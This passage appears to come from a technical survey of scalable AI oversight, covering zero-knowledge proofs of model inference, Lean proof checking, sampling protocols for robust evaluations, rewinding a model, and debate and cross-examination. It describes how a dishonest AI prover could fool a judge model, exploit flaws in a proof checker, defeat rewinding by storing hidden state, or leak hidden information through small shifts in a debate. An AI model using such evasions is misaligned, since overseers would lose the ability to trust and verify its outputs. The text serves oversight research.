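An AI model can replace the human judge, and many debate experiments already use one. A neural network with known weights is a circuit, unlike a person, so a prover can write the network's computation as equations and the encoding works again.

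Cryptographers have built systems for this purpose, known as zero-knowledge proofs of inference or zkML. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that the operator of a model first publishes a commitment to it, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, the operator then supplies a proof that this model produced it from the given input. The original purpose was commercial, since a customer who pays for a large model wants to know that the provider hasn't substituted a cheaper one. *zkComposer* (2026) points out that customers could check this by rerunning the model if the provider revealed its weights.

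With a proof of this kind, an overseer could accept the result of 10,000 judgments by a model without repeating any of them. The main obstacle so far is the computation and memory that proving requires. The earliest practical systems handled image classifiers with millions of parameters. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), zkLLM was the first system to prove the output of a language model with 13 billion parameters. Many systems turn the whole model into a single circuit, and the memory this requires limits which models they can handle, according to *zkComposer*. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, instead break a model into basic operations and prove each with a specialised method, which makes proving up to six times faster than an earlier general-purpose system. But for the largest models, the extra computation is still orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use, according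 to *Beyond Training*, which found no commercial product of this kind at any of the four vendors it examined.

Even if producing the proof took almost no computation, it would establish only that a particular model, given a particular clause, output "acceptable", not that the clause is acceptable. If the model has a weakness, a prover can look for clauses that exploit it and attach a valid proof to each wrong verdict. Publishing the weights lets everyone rerun the model but also makes this search easier.

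Comparing the model's verdicts with a lawyer's on a random sample measures only the average error rate. If the two agree 99.9% of the time, they will disagree on about ten of 10,000 typical clauses. They could disagree more often on a dishonest prover's clauses, which may not be typical. Certifying a particular contract requires knowing that the model was right about all 10,000 clauses, and the bound of 9,500 questions applies to that claim too.

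Training can make the judge harder to fool. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train a weak but trusted network, the verifier, to question a stronger one, the prover, using examples with known answers. Most machine learning reduces average error, but for safety-critical systems they would prefer to reduce the verifier's worst-case error, so that no input has a high chance of fooling it. Training on examples can only approximate this, since the examples cover a small part of what a prover might submit.

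### Letting a computer check every step

The relativization heuristic does not apply to questions that have an exact formal statement, because a fixed program can check the answer and no human needs to judge the steps. Hammond and Adam-Day describe work by Amit and colleagues on self-proving models, which learn to prove to a fixed verifier that their outputs are correct. People design the verifier by hand, so its guarantee doesn't depend on how well the model has learned. Hammond and Adam-Day want to handle tasks that are hard to state formally, such as a programming job whose description is in ordinary language and assumes knowledge of the world.

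Formal checking has advanced furthest in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers normally do this because there are so many steps. Writing a proof in the necessary detail used to take people years, but AI has changed that. In September 2026, Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that an internal model at Anthropic had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can formally verify their own results.

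If a computer can check all the steps, there is little reason to check a random few. A PCP could reduce how much the computer has to read, but an ordinary proof checker already saves mathematicians from reading the steps.

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026 show how common Lean proofs have become. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promised more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) estimates that around 45% of the papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), written shortly after the release, reported that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

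Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at its head, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one the paper claims to prove. Xena counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Xena recommends several tests before anyone relies on code written by an AI, partly because AI systems may exploit flaws in the checker. Lean has had a soundness bug. As of November 2026, nobody had carried out these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers.

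Comparing two statements still requires human judgment, but much less than checking a proof does. A mathematician reads the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page, and Lean checks the thousands of steps that follow. This works because mathematicians agree on what the definitions mean and which steps are valid. A lawyer could formalise some parts of a contract, such as whether the payments add up or two deadlines conflict. But whether a clause gives the buyer "reasonable" notice depends on what a court or an experienced lawyer would consider reasonable, so someone would need to check a formal version of that rule against their judgment, case by case.

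## When is it enough to check a random sample of the human judgments?

Random checks fail for the contract with 10,000 clauses because one false verdict can reverse the conclusion. Other evaluations depend much less on any single judgment. Suppose 900 of 1,001 reviewers would approve a proposal and 101 would reject it. To report a majority for rejection, a prover must falsify at least 400 verdicts, and a handful of random checks will probably find one of them.

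In a July 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen and colleagues developed four protocols in which a single AI model convinces a human of the result of a long evaluation. The human answers only a few questions, and no opponent points out the model's errors. Three of the protocols require a result that tolerates some wrong answers, and the fourth requires a source of answers with a special mathematical form. In this section, a query is one question to the human or to another oracle.

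### How many wrong answers a result tolerates

Suppose a person answers ℓ questions in an evaluation, and a known program computes the result from the answers. The evaluation is an ε-robust computation if the result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the answers change. If ε is less than 1/ℓ, that fraction is less than one answer, so every evaluation meets the condition.

| Evaluation | Changes it tolerates | False answers needed to reverse it | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
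|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 clauses must be acceptable, and one is not | 0 | 1 (0.01%) | 9,500 |
| A vote of 501 to 500 | 0 | 1 (0.1%) | 951 |
| A vote of 900 to 101 | 399 | 400 (40%) | 6 |

The contract is a chain of "and" steps (clause 1 is acceptable, and clause 2 is acceptable, and so on). It has no robustness, because a single "no" changes the result from "safe" to "unsafe". The forum post *Debate update* (2020) distinguished arguments small enough for someone to find any single flaw from arguments "robust enough that it is correct unless it has many flaws". It expressed doubt that either kind could justify many important decisions.

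Chen and colleagues require robustness for every possible input, which rules out even a majority vote, since some votes are close. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) require it only for the input at hand. By their definition, a contract with 200 bad clauses is robust, because a prover has to falsify 200 verdicts to pass it off as safe. A verifier who checks 149 random clauses will catch at least one false verdict 95% of the time. But the verifier doesn't know how many clauses are bad, and if there were only one, the same 149 checks would miss it 98.5% of the time.

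For a vote, the verifier doesn't need to know the true margin in advance. Suppose the prover's record shows 900 approvals and 101 rejections. If the real majority is against the proposal, at most 500 people approve of it, so at least 400 of the recorded approvals are false. Six random checks will probably reveal this, even if the proposal really lost by only 501 to 500. If the record shows 501 approvals and 500 rejections, the verifier can see that it would need 951 checks.

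### When later questions depend on earlier answers

Many evaluations choose each question based on earlier answers. Suppose the first question is which country's law governs a contract, and the next 1,000 questions depend on the answer. A prover who falsifies the first answer then asks 1,000 questions about the wrong law. The resulting record differs from the true one in 1,001 entries, although the prover falsified only one answer.

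Chen and colleagues therefore count errors level by level. Level 1 contains the questions that depend on no earlier answers, level 2 those that depend only on answers from level 1, and so on. To test for robustness, they change some of the person's true answers at level 1. They then work out which level 2 questions follow from the changed answers, change some of the person's true answers to those questions, and continue to the last level. The evaluation is ε-robust if the result stays the same whenever the changes across all levels total at most εℓ. An answer therefore counts as wrong only if the person would have answered that question differently.

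In the example, the false answer about the governing law counts as one error. If the two laws lead to opposite conclusions, the evaluation is not robust, no matter how many questions follow.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works when only a few questions are decisive. Suppose 101 lawyers each say which law governs, and there are 1,000 answers to other questions. To change the majority answer on the governing law, a prover has to falsify 51 of the 1,101 answers, or 4.6%. About 64 random checks will then probably find a falsified answer, as long as the other 1,000 answers are no easier to exploit.

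Redundancy doesn't reduce the work of certifying a result when every question is decisive. Suppose 101 lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses and the majority decides on each clause. If one clause is bad, the prover has to falsify only 51 of 1,010,000 verdicts. That is 0.005%, half the share needed with one lawyer, and a verifier who picks verdicts at random has to check about 57,600. No other way of choosing questions could bring the number below 9,500, because the verifier still has to ask someone about nearly every clause. The extra lawyers do protect the result against one another's honest mistakes. Chen and colleagues list turning the idea of redundancy into a precise model as an open problem.

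### Commit, prove, sample

The simplest of the four protocols uses two cryptographic tools, a hash tree and a succinct argument.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of, say, 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same string. To build a hash tree over a list, the prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one string remains. This string, the root, is a commitment to the whole list, because a different entry would give a different root. To open one entry out of 10,000, the prover reveals the entry and the 14 neighbouring hashes that the verifier needs to recompute the root.

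In a succinct argument, a prover uses a short exchange to convince a verifier that it has a list with some property, without sending the list. Chen and colleagues use Joe Kilian's 1992 protocol, in which the prover writes a PCP, commits to it with a hash tree and opens the few places that the verifier picks. The exchange is called an "argument" because a prover with unlimited computing power could cheat.

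With these tools, the protocol has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole evaluation, lists all ℓ questions with their answers, and sends the root of a hash tree over the list.
2. The prover gives a succinct argument that it has a list matching this root, and that with these answers the program asks exactly these questions and produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover opens them.
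4. The person answers the questions in those entries. The verifier rejects if any answer differs from the recorded one.

Suppose the claimed result is false. Step 2 has established that the recorded answers lead to that result. Because the evaluation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of them must then be wrong. The chance that all the opened entries happen to be correct is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) ≤ e⁻² ≈ 0.135.

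Chen and colleagues also allow for the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography, and they give a loose bound of 1/2 on the total soundness error. Checking 3/ε entries reduces the chance of missing every wrong answer to 5%. For ε = 1%, that is about 300 checks.

The proof in step 2 must show that the prover knows a suitable list, not only that one exists. A 256-bit root is far shorter than the list, so a great many lists share the same root, even though nobody can find two of them. Chen and colleagues therefore use an argument *of knowledge*, which means that anyone who could restart a successful prover from the same point many times could extract the list from it. The wrong answers can then be counted in one definite list, which the prover fixed before the verifier chose what to check.

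### What the proof covers and what the sample covers

A prover could record 1,001 true verdicts, 900 of them approvals, and report that the proposal lost. Checking the verdicts would not expose the false report, because every verdict is correct. A random sample of steps would also almost certainly miss one arithmetic slip or misquoted answer among a million. A program can check these steps, so the PCP inside the succinct argument can encode them, and the argument rules out all such errors. No program can check whether the person would have given the recorded answers, so the random sample is needed only for that. The sample needs robustness because no encoding has spread out the errors in those answers.

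This division also makes the sample readable. The person answers an ordinary question from the evaluation, such as whether a certain clause is acceptable, and a computer handles everything in code. In the probabilistically checkable debates of Condon and colleagues, by contrast, a randomly chosen bit means nothing to a human reader.

The honest prover has to know the person's answers, which an AI model would usually have to predict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in their work on debate that AI systems can do this very accurately, and they ask what happens if the predictions are only approximately correct. A model that predicts 99.9% of the answers correctly would fail a check of 299 entries about 26% of the time if a single mismatch meant rejection. But if a false result requires at least 1% wrong answers, the verifier can instead check 700 entries and reject at the third mismatch. The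 honest model then fails about 3% of the time, and a prover with a false result passes about 3% of the time.

### The costs of the four protocols

The other protocols replace the cryptography or the robustness condition. In the table, n is the length of the input, D is the longest chain of steps in the program, and d is the number of levels of questions. The entries leave out constants, logarithmic factors and any increase from stronger cryptography or a smaller soundness error.

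| Protocol | Sound against | Questions to the person | Rounds of messages | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, independent questions | Any prover | 1/ε | D | εℓD + 1/ε + n |
| Robust, dependent questions | Any prover | d/ε | dD | d(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Provers with limited computing power | 1 | Logarithmic | n |

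Without a hash tree, the verifier has no fixed list and must ask the prover for each entry. This is safe if no question depends on an earlier answer, because the input then determines every question. The prover can give an interactive proof that the entries contain the right questions, and the person checks the answers, so only one reply is correct for each entry. The verifier checks the rest of the list with an interactive version of the PCP of proximity, which guarantees that it will probably reject if the true list is far from every list that leads to the claimed result. Robustness ensures that the true list is that far away when the claim is false.

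The prover has more freedom with two levels because the questions at level 2 depend on answers at level 1, most of which the verifier never sees. A proof of proximity can establish only that *some* level 1 list close to the true one leads to the opened questions. A dishonest prover could therefore use one such list for some entries and another for the rest.

Chen and colleagues prevent this with checksums. At the start, the prover sends a checksum of each level, computed with an error-correcting code so that at most one list close to the true one can match it. The prover then has to stick to that list. The verifier works backwards from the result to level 1, using one proof of proximity for each level.

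Even a prover with unlimited computing power can't find a way around the checksums, but they are long. For 10,000 questions of 1,000 bits each and ε = 1%, the length Chen and colleagues suggest is about five million bits per level, half the length of the full list. The root of a hash tree fixes all the levels at once and takes only 256 bits.

In this protocol, the bound of d/ε questions grows with the number of levels, d. If every question depends on the answer just before it, d equals ℓ, and the bound is larger than the number of questions in the evaluation, so the verifier would do better to ask the person all of them. With a hash tree, the number of levels doesn't affect the person's work.

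### One query to a low-degree oracle

The remaining protocol doesn't require robustness, but it does assume that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field and that the verifier can query it at any point of the field.

Suppose an oracle squares its input modulo 11. A program queries it on 3 and 5, and the true answers are 9 and 3. The prover describes the questions with the polynomial G(t) = 2t + 1, since G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5, and the answers with F(t) = (2t + 1)². Suppose the prover changes the answer for 5 from 3 to 4. It then needs a different polynomial for F. If the new polynomial also has degree at most 2, it agrees with (2t + 1)² at no more than two of the eleven points. The verifier picks one of these points t at random, asks the prover for G(t) and F(t), and asks the oracle for the square of G(t). The oracle's answer differs from F(t) with probability at least 9/11.

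In the full protocol, the prover commits to F and G with a polynomial commitment. This works like a hash tree, but the prover can reveal the value at any point and prove that it comes from a polynomial of limited degree. As before, a succinct argument shows that the program, with these questions and answers, reaches the claimed result. If the program asks 10,000 questions and the oracle has degree 20, a false F agrees with the true one at most at about 200,000 points. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a single random query therefore fails to detect a false F with probability below 10⁻³³.

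At t = 4 the verifier would query the oracle at 9, a point the program never queried. A lawyer can't answer questions about such points, so Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, which one can extend to low-degree polynomials. Someone the verifier trusts then has to compute the extended value from the whole database. The researchers see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

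### Why the impossibility results still stand

The theorem of Barbara and colleagues rules out few-query verification for computations in general, but not for these special cases. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes the kind of computation behind the theorem. As an illustration, each row in a table of random bits could stand for a candidate drug molecule and each column for a laboratory test, with 0 meaning a pass. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test. Checking this for a given molecule is another chain of "and" steps, so if the molecule fails just one test, a single false result is enough to make it appear to pass them all.

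The underlying argument works only if there are two possible judges who differ on only one question and whose answers lead to opposite results. No such pair exists in a robust evaluation, because judges with opposite results must differ on more than a fraction ε of the questions. No such pair exists for a low-degree oracle either.

Chiesa and colleagues name three ways to avoid the impossibility: an honest opponent, a robust computation, or an oracle that signs its answers, as the lawyer does with every verdict.

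### Fixing the record by rewinding the model

A hash tree keeps the prover from changing its record, assuming nobody can find two texts with the same hash. Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should depend on such unproven assumptions now that AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny.

Their alternative works when the verifier controls the computer that runs the model. Once the model has prepared its record, the verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state and asks for one part of the record. It then restores the snapshot and asks for another part. The model has no memory of the first request, so its second reply can't depend on it. This has the same effect as putting the record in writing so that the model can no longer change it. The method works even against a model with unlimited computing power, but it fails if the model can store anything in a place that the verifier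 doesn't restore.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts the digit from six pixels of a picture, with 59.4% accuracy. Each evaluation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one picture and tested whether most of the predictions matched a proposed digit. As the number of predictions grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as direct evaluation, while the prover took about 59 times as long.

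They chose 50 pictures for which the vote was not close, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real tasks are robust. They also point out that a plain majority vote doesn't need a prover, because the verifier could estimate the result by sampling about as many guesses as it queried anyway. A prover is useful when the program processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions. Without a prover, the verifier can't sample the questions at level 5 until it knows the answers at levels 1 to 4. The prover's record already contains those answers.

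### Keeping the sample secret

These protocols need an exchange of messages, because the verifier must not reveal its sample until the prover has fixed the record. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) removes the exchange. A setup procedure chooses the sample in advance and hides it in a secret key, which the verifier keeps. The prover can then write a single short proof and update it as the evaluation continues.

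The secrecy is essential. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that no such scheme works, even for a majority vote, if the public setup information is short and anyone can check the proof by a fixed rule that makes few queries. Their argument starts with an honest proof for a vote in which all 10,000 people say "yes", and the rule checks 299 of their answers. If those 299 people still say "yes" but everyone else says "no", the same proof passes, although the vote is now 9,701 to 299 against. Most of the argument is about how to choose the people's answers before the setup takes place, as the model requires.

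### What sampling asks of an evaluation tree

An evaluation tree is less robust than a single vote because it combines answers in layers. Suppose each node in a tree has three children and adopts their majority answer, and all the leaves, the questions at the bottom, have the answer "yes". To change the root to "no", a prover has to change two of the root's children, two children of each of those, and so on. In a tree of depth h, changing 2ʰ of the 3ʰ leaves is therefore enough.

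| Depth | Leaves | Leaves that change the root | Share | Random checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 13% | 22 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 1.7% | 172 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.05 million | 0.03% | About 10,000 |

If the same 59,049 leaves were combined in a single vote, the prover would have to change more than half of them, and five checks would be enough. The layered tree still requires far fewer checks than checking every leaf, but the number grows with the tree's depth.

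The table assumes that a program computes the majorities. In amplification, a human combines the answers at every node, so each node is another human judgment, and one false judgment at the root reverses the result. A uniform sample would have to include 95% of the 88,573 nodes in a tree of depth 10 to catch that error with 95% probability. The verifier can do much better by checking the upper nodes more often.

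Suppose it draws each node at depth i with probability proportional to the node's weight, 2⁻ⁱ. A false answer at a node requires either a bad step there or false answers at two of its children, which together weigh as much as the node. If the root's answer is false, the bad steps in the tree therefore have a total weight of at least 1, the root's weight. All the nodes together weigh about 171, so each draw finds a bad step with probability at least 1/171, and 511 draws give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This method works for any tree in which each step would still give the right answer if one of its three sub-answers were wrong. It doesn't help with a tree of "and" steps, where any one node can decide the result.

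Goldwasser and Kalai note that a robust final result can rest on intermediate results that are not robust, so a reliable root doesn't make the answers below it reliable. In the tree of depth 10, two false leaves out of 59,049 are enough to make the node directly above them false. Sampling the tree to confirm the root therefore doesn't justify using an answer from the middle elsewhere.

The protocol with a hash tree also requires the prover to work out the whole evaluation tree and commit to it before the verifier samples. With ten sub-questions per question and ten levels below the root, the bottom level alone has ten billion questions. Irving describes amplification and debate as ways to speed up a computation that would take exponential work if someone followed every branch. In amplification, a trained model answers the question directly, and nobody writes out the tree that is supposed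 to justify the answer. If the model fills in a branch only after the verifier has chosen it, the model can invent one that supports its answer.

Rewinding partly solves this problem. If the model is deterministic, a snapshot of it determines its answer at every node, including nodes nobody has visited. The verifier could restore the snapshot before each request, sample nodes by weight, and have a person compare each node's answer with its children's answers. For a tree of depth 10 in which each step tolerates one wrong sub-answer, 511 comparisons would in principle be enough, without a written tree or a succinct argument. But an honest model's answers would have to be almost perfectly consistent across nodes it had never considered together. If it failed 1% of the comparisons, it would look worse than a model that had falsified only the root, which would fail about 0.6%.

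## Does it help to let an opponent choose what is checked?

One bad clause among 10,000 is hard to find at random but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. If an opponent of the prover searches the whole record and names one step, the judge only has to check that step. Researchers call this format cross-examination. A PCP spreads an error over many places so that random checks will hit it, which is unnecessary if the opponent is able and willing to find the error.

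### One wrong gate

Suppose three reviewers vote on a proposal and a small circuit computes the majority. Reviewers a and c vote yes (1) and b votes no (0), so the proposal passes. Alice claims that it failed, and the rules require her to write down the value of every gate:

| Gate | Rule | True value | Alice's value | Does it follow from her other values? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a and b | 0 | 0 | Yes |
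| 2 | a or b | 1 | 0 | No |
| 3 | c and gate 2 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 4 (output) | gate 1 or gate 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

Bob points to gate 2. The judge looks up a and b, sees that "1 or 0" is 1, and decides against Alice. If Bob had pointed to gate 4, the judge would have found nothing wrong there and Alice would have won.

If Alice's output is false, Bob can find a bad gate by computing the true values himself and checking hers in order. At the first gate where her value is wrong, the inputs are still correct, so her value can't follow from them. If all of Alice's values are true, every accusation fails. The judge needs no encoding or randomness, and the verdict is always correct if both debaters play perfectly.

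In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits that the judge has to read. Bob's pointer takes log(size) bits, where the size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs take three more, which gives

log(size) + 3.

This is 5 bits for the small circuit, 17 for a circuit with 10,000 gates and 33 for one with a billion. Most of these bits give the address of the disputed gate.

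The debaters could also start at the circuit's output and work back towards its input, taking turns to choose which input of the current gate to follow. The judge then reads one bit per level and one bit of the circuit's input. This works well for shallow circuits, but in a chain of 10,000 gates, each depending on the one before, the judge would read 10,001 bits instead of 17.

### Steps that only a person can judge

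This argument doesn't depend on how a gate works internally, so a gate can be a question to a person, such as whether clause 4,217 is acceptable. If Bob points to that gate, the judge asks the person. Cross-examination therefore still works with a human-judgment oracle, although the PCP theorem does not.

The argument about two people who differ on one question out of 10,000 also doesn't apply when an opponent chooses what is checked. Bob can predict the person's answers as well as Alice can, so he can tell the verifier which question to ask.

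Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their 2023 theory of doubly-efficient debate on this idea. They proved that a debate can settle the result of any computation of T steps, some of which are questions to human judgment, by asking people only a constant number of questions, however large T is. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. An honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the original debate model, the honest side might have had to simulate exponentially many steps.

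The result also covers tasks in which Alice has to come up with something herself, such as a plan. She argues step by step that the plan is good, and Bob may dispute any step. People don't have to read the whole argument, but the theorem applies only if they could check all of it given enough time.

A person answers the disputed question only during training. Once the models are in use, they debate without people, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raises no objection, so they rely on his silence in place of a human check.

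### A record too long to write down

"Cross-examination" originally meant questioning separate copies of a debater, an idea that Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020). This is easy with a language model, because one can run the same model again without the earlier messages of the debate.

Separate copies can force Alice to commit to something too long to write down. As noted earlier, a ring with an odd number of points has no valid colouring in red and blue. If the ring has 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 points, Alice can claim to have a valid colouring but cannot write it out, so the judge asks one copy for the colour of one point and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. Neither copy knows the other's question. If each copy always gives the same answer to the same question, the answers define one fixed colouring, in which some two neighbours must have the same colour.

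In this example Bob can find the clash with about 100 questions. He asks copies of Alice for the colours at the two ends of a long stretch. If the colours don't fit an alternating pattern, he asks for the colour in the middle and continues with the half where the pattern breaks. If Alice's answers to the same question vary, Bob can ask several copies until two of them disagree, and show the disagreement to the judge.

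Barnes and Christiano's idea extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because the halving trick works for the ring but not for most such problems. The copies must also be unable to coordinate their answers. A hash tree would also commit Alice, but only to a record she has actually produced.

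### How much does the judge have to read?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read for the honest debater always to be able to win. Here a query is a look at one bit, either of the transcript or of the input that the debate is about. They proved that

PSPACE/poly = the problems with debate query complexity O(log n),

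where n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is slightly larger than PSPACE. The computer may also use a helper text of polynomial length, which can depend on n but not on the particular input.

The proof that O(log n) queries are enough starts from an ordinary debate whose judge reads everything. After that debate, Alice also writes down the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob points to one that is wrong. The new judge checks that gate instead of running the circuit. Conversely, a judge who reads a · log n bits can reach fewer than nᵃ different places, so a table of polynomial length can describe everything such a judge might do.

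For an input of n = 1,000,000 bits, they put the number of queries at around 20, since log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9. That figure is for the simplest problems. By their formula, a circuit with a million gates takes 23 queries, one with n² gates takes 43, and one with n³ gates takes 63. These numbers are still small, but in the last case Alice would have to write down 10¹⁸ values, and the query count doesn't include that work.

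The judge cannot do much better than log n if the answer depends on every bit of the input. For example, suppose the question is whether the number of ones in the input is even or odd, and consider two inputs that differ in a single bit. Alice argues as she honestly would about one input, and Bob argues as he honestly would about the other. The transcript is a proper debate about either input, so the judge can find out who is right only by reading the bit where they differ. That bit could be any of the n bits. A judge who reads q bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, has fewer than 2^q positions that could ever be read, so q must be at least log n.

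Letting the judge toss coins barely reduces the number of queries it needs. With fewer than log n − 3 queries, the judge can reach less than an eighth of the n places for any given outcome of the coins. For at least seven eighths of the places, the judge sees the same thing with either input and is wrong about one of the two. The average error is then at least 7/16, above the 1/3 that the definition allows. With a million bits, a judge that tosses coins therefore still needs at least 17 queries.

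This is consistent with the theorem on probabilistically checkable debates, whose verifier reads only a constant number of bits of the debate. Condon and colleagues and Drucker don't count the bits of the input, so their verifier may read all of it. For the even-or-odd question, it could ignore the debate and count the ones itself, which would take a million queries under the newer measure.

If a person has to rule on a million-word contract, reading it is most of the work, so the count should include that reading. The older count is reasonable when the question fits on a page and a computer handles the encoding. Neither count measures how many questions people have to answer.

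### When people disagree

So far, a person has given one definite answer to each question. In practice, one expert may accept a clause that another rejects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this with an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. Their debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would say "yes" to the next question.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using independent copies so that neither can react to the other's number. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the result is at most Alice's probability, the record continues with "yes", and otherwise with "no".
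3. Bob may stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability.
4. If he does, the judge puts that question to people many times and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's number. If he never does, the last entry in the record is the verdict.

In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study because she estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

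Even with a perfect opponent, Alice could now shift each probability by an amount too small to dispute, and over many steps these shifts could change the result. The theorem therefore also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing the probability of every answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ.

If a contract passes only when all 10,000 of its clauses do, and people accept each clause with probability 99.99%, the contract passes only 37% of the time. If they accept each clause with probability 100%, it always passes. A shift of 0.01 percentage points in the probability for each clause changes the result by 63 points, so K is at least 6,300. But in a vote of 1,001 reviewers who each approve with probability 90%, the probabilities would have to fall by about 40 points to change the majority decision, and K = 2.5 is enough.

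The number of human answers needed grows with K², because Alice's probabilities have to be accurate to within a fraction of 1/K and estimating a share twice as precisely takes four times as many answers. Estimating a share to within five percentage points takes about 400 answers, and estimating it to within half a point takes about 40,000. The debate saves labour only if K is well below √T, where T is the number of steps in the computation. For a million steps, √T is 1,000.

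The constants are also large. In the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. This number doesn't grow with the length of the debate, but it is too large to be practical, so the theorem shows how the effort scales rather than how much a real debate would require.

Shifts too small to affect the verdict can still convey information that the judge never asked for. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study this in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice argues correctly that it is, but she slants her evidence so that it also points to neglected maintenance. They prove that if Alice shifts every probability by a small enough Δ, an honest Bob has no grounds for a challenge and the verdict stays almost as reliable as before. Even so, the information about the hidden point grows at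 least in proportion to Δ²T until the judge has learned all of it.

For K = 1, the shifts in their theorem are below about 0.04 percentage points. If people are evenly divided on each question, the debate would have to run for millions of steps before such shifts revealed much. A less strict protocol would leave more room for them. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues also let Bob challenge the average error over a window of recent steps. Checking a window of 100 steps can expose a steady shift one-tenth the size of the smallest that checking a single step can, but the judge has to audit all 100.

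### An opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is

Bob's work in cross-examination takes as long as Alice's. If a tree has 99 sub-claims at each node and five levels below the root, it has about 9.5 billion leaves. The judge needs to check only one of them, but Bob must find the right one. Li and colleagues designed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claims are false.

At each level, Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Everyone has agreed on a simple rule for combining the answers. If Bob shows that her split is too sensitive to single errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one. At the bottom, a person judges a single question.

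Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim and that the majority decides. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. A random pick among the 66 finds a misreported one at least a quarter of the time. The rules forbid a split as close as 50 to 49, where one misreported paper could change the result.

For other rules, Bob is more likely to pick some sub-claims than others. He gives each a weight, keeping the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of answers whose reversal would change the result has a total weight of at least 1. This smallest sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the result is wrong, he finds a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ. The value of ρ is about 4 for the majority with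 two thirds in favour, and n for n sub-claims that must all be true.

Bob reaches a false leaf over d levels with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of exposing a false claim in a tree with 9.5 billion leaves. Honesty is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. An honest Alice always wins if the problem has a suitable split at every level, and an honest Bob wins against any false claim with high probability after enough runs.

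Bob now does much the same thing as a random check. In a tree where each node takes the majority of three children and all of them agree, each child gets a weight of 1/2, so ρ is 1.5. With ten levels, this takes 172 runs, the same as the number of random leaves a verifier would need to check without Bob. Li and colleagues note that ε-robustness is the special case in which all the weights are equal.

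The debate still has the important advantage that nobody has to write out the whole tree. In each run, Alice produces only the sub-claims along one path. She can't rescue a false claim by making up the contents of a branch after Bob picks it, because any acceptable split of a false claim must include a false sub-claim.

Li and colleagues also proved that no method that can only put questions to human judgment can do much better. If all the leaves are different and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, an honest Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ questions to be right with probability at least 1 − e. This count includes the answers Bob predicts for himself, so it doesn't contradict cross-examination, in which the person answers one question after Bob has worked through the rest.

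### Able and willing to find the flaw

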